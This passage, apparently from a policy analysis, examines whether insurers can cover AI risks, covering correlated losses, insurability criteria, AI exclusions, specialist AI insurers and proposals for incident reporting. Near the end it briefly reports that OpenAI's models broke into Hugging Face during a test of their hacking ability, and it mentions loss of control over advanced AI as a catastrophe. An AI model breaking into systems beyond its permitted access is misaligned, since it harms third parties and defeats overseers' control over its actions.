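| 0 (independent) | $100 million | about $10 million | about $126 million |
| 0.01 | $100 million | about $100 million | about $525 million |
| 1 (all or none) | $100 million | about $995 million | $10 billion |

A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible. It means that if one policy has a claim, the chance of a claim on any other given policy rises from 1% to about 2%. But there are 9,999 other policies, so the term in square brackets is about 101 and the standard deviation is ten times as large. With a correlation of 1, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. (The $525 million figure also assumes that the claim rate varies from year to year according to a beta distribution, a common choice for this kind of model.)

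The premium has to cover expected claims, expenses and a return on the capital that the insurer holds for bad years. Expected claims are $10,000 per policy in all three cases. EU rules require enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss. If investors want a 10% return on that capital, the return adds about $260 to each premium when losses are independent, $4,250 at a correlation of 0.01, and $99,000 when one failure affects everyone. Few businesses would pay $109,000 a year for $1 million of cover they had a 1% chance of needing.

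Selling more policies normally makes an insurer safer. With a million independent policies, the standard deviation would fall from 10% of the expected loss to 1%. If losses on different policies had a correlation of 0.01, it would stay at almost 100%, however many policies the insurer sold. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, can't diversify this risk as easily as they can natural disasters. A reinsurer can balance Florida hurricanes against Japanese earthquakes, but businesses in Florida and Japan may use the same AI model.

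The weak point in this argument is that nobody knows how correlated losses would be among businesses that use the same model. A bank, a law firm and a plumber give the model different work and check it differently, so most of its errors will hurt only one of them. A loss close to the all-or-none case would require a fault that harmed thousands of customers before anyone noticed. For CGL insurers, the fault would usually also have to injure people, damage property or defame someone.

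Even a small correlation between losses matters. With 10,000 policies, a correlation of 0.0001 doubles the variance of total losses. CSIS points to a precedent in conventional software, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a single faulty update disrupted companies around the world. Insurers are right to worry about a shared failure even if they can't estimate its probability.

### Berliner's criteria of insurability

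In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five are actuarial:

- Losses occur at random.
- The largest possible loss is one the insurer could survive.
- The average loss is moderate.
- Losses happen often enough for the insurer to estimate their frequency.
- The customer doesn't know far more about the risk than the insurer.

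Two more criteria concern the market. Premiums must be adequate for the insurer but affordable for the customer, and limits must be high enough for the cover to be worth buying. The last two criteria require the insurance to be legal and consistent with public policy.

In October 2025 Jia and colleagues rated generative AI on all nine, using red for a violation of a criterion under traditional insurance models. They wrote that maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry stood out as problems, and that all the red ratings were on actuarial criteria. They expected losses to become frequent enough to estimate in the medium term. (CSIS cites this assessment but in one passage lists loss frequency as a failure instead of average loss.)

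Jia and colleagues call the ratings subjective and open to debate, and apply them only to generative AI. They consider traditional AI, which classifies data or makes predictions for a narrow task, relatively insurable. Their assessment therefore doesn't support an exclusion as broad as Berkley's, which also covers predictive software.

Leung and colleagues examined which AI risks insurers cover. They compared 55 threats, such as hallucination, biased decisions and deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded or having no public position, with language models helping to find sources. Insurers had a public position in 461 combinations, of which 53% were affirmative cover, 28% were silent and 20% were exclusions.

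Those percentages describe the 26 products studied, not the whole market. Fourteen of the products were AI policies or endorsements, so a high share of affirmative cover was likely. The coders also accepted marketing claims as evidence of cover, so the authors treat their count as an upper bound.

The paper's more useful result comes from testing individual threats against six criteria adapted from Berliner's. Hallucination and model drift met all six. Dependence on a few foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies build products on) failed three, because losses would not be independent, the maximum loss would be unclear, and an adequate premium would be more than customers would pay. The paper concludes that this dependence is the one new barrier to insuring AI. It regards the exclusion of most other AI risks as a choice by particular insurers, since other insurers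 cover many of the same risks.

That conclusion depends partly on the six criteria used, which include moral hazard but have no separate test for information asymmetry, one of the three problems that Jia and colleagues emphasise. The case that hallucination is insurable also relies partly on several insurers offering a price for it, but insurers sometimes misprice new risks. Still, both studies identify a very large loss from a shared failure as a serious obstacle, and neither shows that ordinary AI errors are uninsurable.

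### A blanket exclusion or a cap

Kalinich's contrast is an argument against a blanket exclusion. If insurers can absorb a $400 million loss at one company, the risk of correlated losses justifies limiting what they pay when an upstream failure affects many customers at once, but not denying a much smaller claim over one company's chatbot.

A sublimit could do this. Suppose each of the 10,000 policies paid up to $1 million for an isolated AI error but only $50,000 for a loss from a failure at a shared provider. The worst case would fall from $10 billion to $500 million, and customers would keep full cover for isolated errors. Chubb's exclusion of widespread incidents is similar but removes cover for them entirely. Leung and colleagues predict that more insurers will adopt sublimits or exclusions for failures at AI providers.

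Such a clause would be harder to apply than a blanket exclusion, because the insurer and the customer would have to agree on what counts as a shared failure. If a model gave the same bad advice to 300 companies, their claims might arrive over several years, and the first might look like an isolated error. Insurers might reasonably prefer a simpler rule for a small business's policy, where investigating the customer's AI could cost more than the premium. But a small business that uses AI only incidentally adds little risk, so the insurer could save the same effort by leaving AI covered.

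Opacity and thin data don't justify a blanket exclusion either, at least for ordinary uses. An insurer unsure of a risk can charge more, offer a lower limit or ask the customer to keep a person in charge of important decisions. Full exclusion is easier to justify when a customer uses AI for something dangerous and can't show that it has tested the system.

### Selling the cover separately

Insurers may also have a commercial motive, because cover they remove from a standard policy can become a separate product. "When exclusions arise, new markets open," Big “I” told insurance agents, citing Testudo's policy as an example. Coverager's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity with Atrium and QBE* reports rising demand for such cover as exclusions spread.

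Businesses seem willing to pay for cover of generative-AI risks. More than two thirds of the buyers in Jia and colleagues' survey said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though the Geneva Association (2025) cautions that this willingness is surprisingly high. All the respondents already used generative AI at work, and people often overstate in surveys what they would pay.

Some insurers both exclude AI risks and sell cover for them. AXA, one of the two groups that filed the most AI exclusions in the Insuraviews sample, also sells an endorsement that adds generative-AI cover to its cyber policies. AXA may be excluding the risk so that it can sell the cover separately, or it may be sincerely trying to move AI losses into policies designed for them. Testudo benefits from the exclusions but did not write them. An insurer that only removes cover may lose the customer to a competitor.

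A better test of motive would be whether premiums fall when insurers add the exclusion. Insurers have long charged to cover mistakes that people make in drawings, estimates and advertisements. As businesses give that work to AI, an exclusion removes losses that the old premium covered, although insurers could argue that they owe no discount because they never charged for AI. A customer who accepts the exclusion at the same premium and then buys a separate AI policy could pay twice for the same cover.

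## Whether insurers that exclude AI can also govern its risks

Insurers have sometimes made their customers safer, a practice that legal scholars call regulation by insurance. An insurer that excludes AI gives up much of its influence over how customers use it. That matters less if insurers never had such influence, or if someone else is selling AI cover on terms that reward careful use.

### Four ways to influence customers

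In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can regulate some risks better than governments can, partly because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. Most of the examples below come from their condensed version for the Cato Institute.

- **Price.** Car insurers often take 20% off the premium for a car with a Lojack tracker, which helps the police to find it if someone steals it.
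- **Conditions.** A cyber insurer may sell a policy only to companies that use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.
- **Inspection.** Pollution insurers send engineers to landfills to check how the operators built them.
- **Refusal.** An insurer can turn a customer away, or exclude one activity from the customer's policy.

Fire safety combines all four. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 to write model safety codes, and CSIS notes that state and local governments almost always adopt them. Insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code, set prices accordingly, and give discounts for sprinklers. An owner who ignores the code may be unable to buy fire insurance.

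Critics reply that most of these measures only offset the moral hazard that insurance creates. A sprinkler discount makes an insured owner more careful, but not necessarily more careful than an uninsured owner.

### Regulating by withdrawal

The sceptical argument about AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Insurers can govern a risk only through cover that they sell.
2. Mainstream insurers are withdrawing cover for AI.
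3. Specialist insurers cannot replace that cover at scale.
4. So insurance cannot now govern AI risk.

CSIS argues that insurers are already the most important regulators of AI use in the United States. It says they are "regulating by withdrawal", because many businesses can't afford to do anything they can't insure. In its main example, the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports required the insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

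A tanker owner cannot do business without insurance, but a company whose policy excludes AI keeps the rest of its cover and can still use AI. Few customers or landlords ask for proof of AI cover. The comparison with tankers would be closer if they started asking, or if a contract required standard liability cover that the exclusion had narrowed.

Rajiv Dattani, co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), told the Financial Times that legal liabilities had held back AI use at larger companies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. But AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as moving money or changing software.

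An exclusion can change behaviour if it is narrow enough. Ben-Shahar and Logue imagine a consumer policy that excludes purchases from one dishonest seller, which would warn buyers and reduce the seller's sales. An insurer could similarly exclude AI diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, which would give hospitals a reason to keep doctors involved. ISO's CG 40 47 exclusion gives them no such reason, because it applies equally to careful and careless users.

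Even a blanket exclusion can encourage care, because the business must pay for its own AI losses. Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million injury, and $60,000 of testing a year would cut the chance to 1%. The testing is worth its cost because it prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year. Whether the company has a financial reason to do it depends on its insurance and its wealth.

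| The company's position | What testing saves the company per year | Worth $60,000 to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| No cover, and can pay $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| No cover, and has only $2 million | $20,000 | No |
| Full cover, at the same premium with or without testing | $0 | No |
| Full cover, at a premium that reflects testing | $100,000 | Yes |

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the full judgment against it, as when a company with only $2 million owes $10 million or more. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts this among the distortions that affect whether insurance reduces harm. An exclusion leaves such a company with too little reason to be careful, and the injured person with at most a fifth of what they are owed.

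CGL insurers have mostly treated AI as in the third row, since they have not priced it. Replacing this unpriced silent cover with an exclusion may therefore encourage more care by a company that could pay its own losses. But the company must work out which precautions are worth paying for without the claims experience an insurer could have shared.

### How far mainstream insurers have withdrawn

The second premise is only partly true so far, because insurers have filed many more exclusions than they are known to have added to customers' policies.

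CSIS also relies on a table from the Geneva Association, adapted from work by Aon, that shows whether eight types of corporate insurance cover 14 AI risks. Of the 112 combinations, 13 have cover available, nine have limited cover and 90 have none. CSIS treats the table as evidence that insurers are retreating, but a table of ordinary business risks would also consist mostly of exclusions. A workers' compensation policy, for example, would not pay for defamation whether or not AI wrote it. The 22 combinations with some cover average more than one per risk, although a few risks have none.

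Better evidence comes from professional liability insurance. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 insurers in that market moved from policies that did not mention AI to either explicit AI cover or absolute exclusions. Leung and colleagues similarly describe a market that is "sorting AI risk by peril" instead of simply shrinking. However, more exclusions may follow. According to CSIS, ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

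Insurers could also exempt some AI uses from their exclusions, for example any system that the customer has disclosed and an auditor can check. Customers would then have a reason to keep records and accept testing. CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to restore cover for systems that pass an independent check. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes making good risk management a condition of full cover. Beazley's underwriters already ask structured questions about AI governance before agreeing to cover a customer.

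Exclusions of this kind seem a plausible next step, because insurers could stop covering the uses they can't see while keeping careful customers. They would suit large companies best. A small firm might lose its cover because an employee used a chatbot that nobody had thought to disclose.

### What specialist insurers sell

Specialists have taken several approaches to AI cover:

- **Munich Re** has sold its aiSure policies since 2018. It agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse. One policy covers a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated itself.
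- **Armilla**, which has the backing of insurers at Lloyd's, covers hallucinations, poor performance and regulatory violations, with limits of up to $25 million per customer.
- **AIUC** offers up to $50 million. Customers must obtain certification against AIUC-1, a safety and reliability standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators test them every quarter. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs is a policyholder.
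- **Testudo** launched its policy in January 2026 for medium and large companies that use generative AI. It pays for lawsuits that arrive while the policy is in force.
- **CFC** has put AI cover into its ordinary products, so its customers don't have to buy a separate AI policy.

AIUC and Munich Re test the systems they insure, so they can influence how customers build and run them. Customers learn less about what to fix from a price based mainly on lawsuit records, which are Testudo's speciality.

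The limits are adequate for most businesses that use AI. A $25 million policy would pay for nearly any chatbot mistake at an ordinary company, though not for the $110 million that Wolf River Electric wants from Google. The small number of customers is a bigger problem. CSIS calls the specialist products "boutique" and says most do not cover users of other companies' models. AXA XL's generative-AI endorsement, for example, covers companies that develop or deploy their own models but not those that use services such as ChatGPT, as most small businesses do.

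For small businesses, the third premise is largely true today. It is less convincing for large companies, which can buy cover that depends on testing. It may also quickly become less true if other insurers copy CFC, because businesses would get AI cover with policies they already buy.

### The cyber precedent

Insurers and their lawyers often compare AI with cyber risk. In the late 1990s a few insurers sold narrow cyber policies with very low limits, while ordinary policies often implicitly covered cyber losses. During the 2000s and 2010s the Insurance Services Office introduced cyber exclusions for commercial general liability policies, and a separate cyber market grew. Large data breaches between 2013 and 2017, including those at Target and Equifax, gave insurers more losses to learn from. In July 2019 Lloyd's told its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses, starting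 with some lines of business in January 2020.

Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI insurance to develop in the same way and think worries about its insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They call cyber insurance a thriving business worth $16.5 billion in the United States alone. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by AIUC, put cyber premiums at about $16 billion worldwide and consider the market stunted. They report that a business with cyber insurance recovers only 28% of its losses from an average breach.

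Whichever figure is right, sales don't measure whether cyber insurance made computers safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, conclude that it did little to improve security. Companies seldom had to report cyber incidents, so insurers had poor data, and attackers kept changing their methods. Most insurers relied on questionnaires, which could establish that a company used multi-factor authentication but not that it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers set premiums mainly by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared.

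In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that many insurers used only questionnaires because closer inspection might have driven clients to competitors. Even after an attack, lawyers sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because someone suing the company might obtain the record.

Cyber insurers may have done somewhat better than this account suggests, though one widely adopted precaution in two decades is still a modest record. That precaution is multi-factor authentication, which Tech Policy Press credits them with helping to make standard. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues also count it as an improvement, but argue that insurers pushed for it too late to limit the ransomware surge.

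CSIS replies that cyber insurers failed because they lacked pooled incident data, auditable standards and a way to see inside their customers' systems. It argues that AI insurers could succeed if they had these from the start. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same paper, which says that cyber insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice. These gaps also explain only part of the failure. An insurer that could easily inspect its customers' systems might still not do so if a competitor offered the same cover after a ten-minute form.

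Medical malpractice insurance provides a more hopeful precedent. Rising premiums in the 1970s led insurers and American anaesthesiologists to pool confidential claims and study what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues. Better equipment and drugs probably contributed too, but the project shows that insurers can improve safety when they share data and reward doctors who use it.

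Learning from old claims is harder in AI than in anaesthesia, because AI systems change much faster than anaesthetics do. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do better with self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough to count, than with chatbots or agents, whose errors may never become public.

### Proposals to strengthen insurers' role

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues cite an estimate from another publication that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover. If it is right, affirmative cover accounts for less than a tenth of the agent losses insurers might have to pay. The figure does not show how much AI risk insurers have excluded, because excluded losses are not part of their exposure.

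The report's 37 authors include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI and staff of Aon and QBE, though not all of them endorse every claim. AIUC has a commercial interest in its message. PYMNTS reports that some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, predicted a $500 billion market for AI-agent insurance by 2030, about thirty times the present cyber insurance market.

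The report argues that large companies could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers build shared standards and data. Its authors would rely on performance tests, as would Frank Schmid of Gen Re, and they expect claims records to go out of date too quickly for insurers to base prices on them. A company would reach such a limit by stacking policies from several insurers. At AIUC's current maximum of $50 million, $1 billion of cover would take twenty policies.

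The report also advises insurers to exclude failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. The proposed billions would therefore cover a company's own AI mistakes but not the correlated losses insurers fear most. To refuse a claim under this exclusion, an insurer would need records good enough to trace the error to the supplier.

CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to run a confidential database of AI incidents. It would be modeled on an aviation scheme that receives tens of thousands of reports a year. Pilots who report near misses to that scheme get anonymity and some protection from punishment. Under the CSIS proposal, companies would have to report severe AI incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory reporting, which makes this the proposal with the widest support. The database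 would still miss many failures, because an AI agent can give plausible wrong answers without anyone noticing.

**Independent verification.** CSIS also wants governments to license organisations that check AI systems against measurable standards. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five such verifiers from July 2027. A company that passes could use the result as evidence in court. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, funded the CSIS paper.

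AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which would give the verifiers a reason to be lenient. CSIS answers that states would license the verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of the five. CSIS's better answer is that an insurer relying on a bad verification would lose its own money. AI Frontiers would go further and make insurance compulsory, but that works only if insurers are willing to sell it.

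CSIS proposes covering extreme losses through a scheme based on American nuclear insurance, in which each operator buys private cover, the industry shares the next layer of losses, and the government covers losses beyond that. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues sketch an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. If the government started paying at too low a level of losses, insurers and developers would have less reason to prevent a disaster.

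CSIS warns that Congress would have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years disputing whether a war exclusion applied to a 2017 cyberattack, with about $1.4 billion at stake. CSIS also wants state regulators to make insurers declare whether each type of policy covers AI, as Lloyd's did for cyber risks.

### Developers and catastrophic harm

Most of this evidence concerns companies that deploy AI, and only some applies to those that build the models. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged OpenAI's policy, has said that insurers don't yet have enough capacity for model providers.

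Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent. A captive can help a developer set money aside for future losses, but the money at risk is still largely the developer's own, so a captive adds little outside scrutiny.

Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI and Anthropic protect customers against some intellectual-property claims, but not against claims for injury or discrimination. A deployer whose insurer excludes AI may therefore have to pay for a model's mistake with little help from the insurer or the developer.

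A contract can't limit claims by anyone who didn't sign it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The two companies had no contract at the time, according to CSIS. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote.

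Insurers could inspect a few developers much more closely than thousands of deployers. They have judged the risk of rare disasters well in the past. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which later proved roughly right. A government report had estimated once in every 20,000 years. But reactors change slowly, and inspectors can visit them. In June 2026 Gallagher Re concluded that insurers could not properly evaluate the most advanced AI models, partly because developers restricted access to them.

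Exclusions make little difference for the largest harms, because ordinary policies could never have paid for them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI. Liability alone is also a weak deterrent at that scale. A developer worth $1 trillion that might cause $5 trillion of harm could lose only a fifth of that amount.

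Schwarcz and Wolff therefore favour laws that require AI companies to test and audit their systems and report harm. They concede that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers, including uncertainty about which safeguards work.
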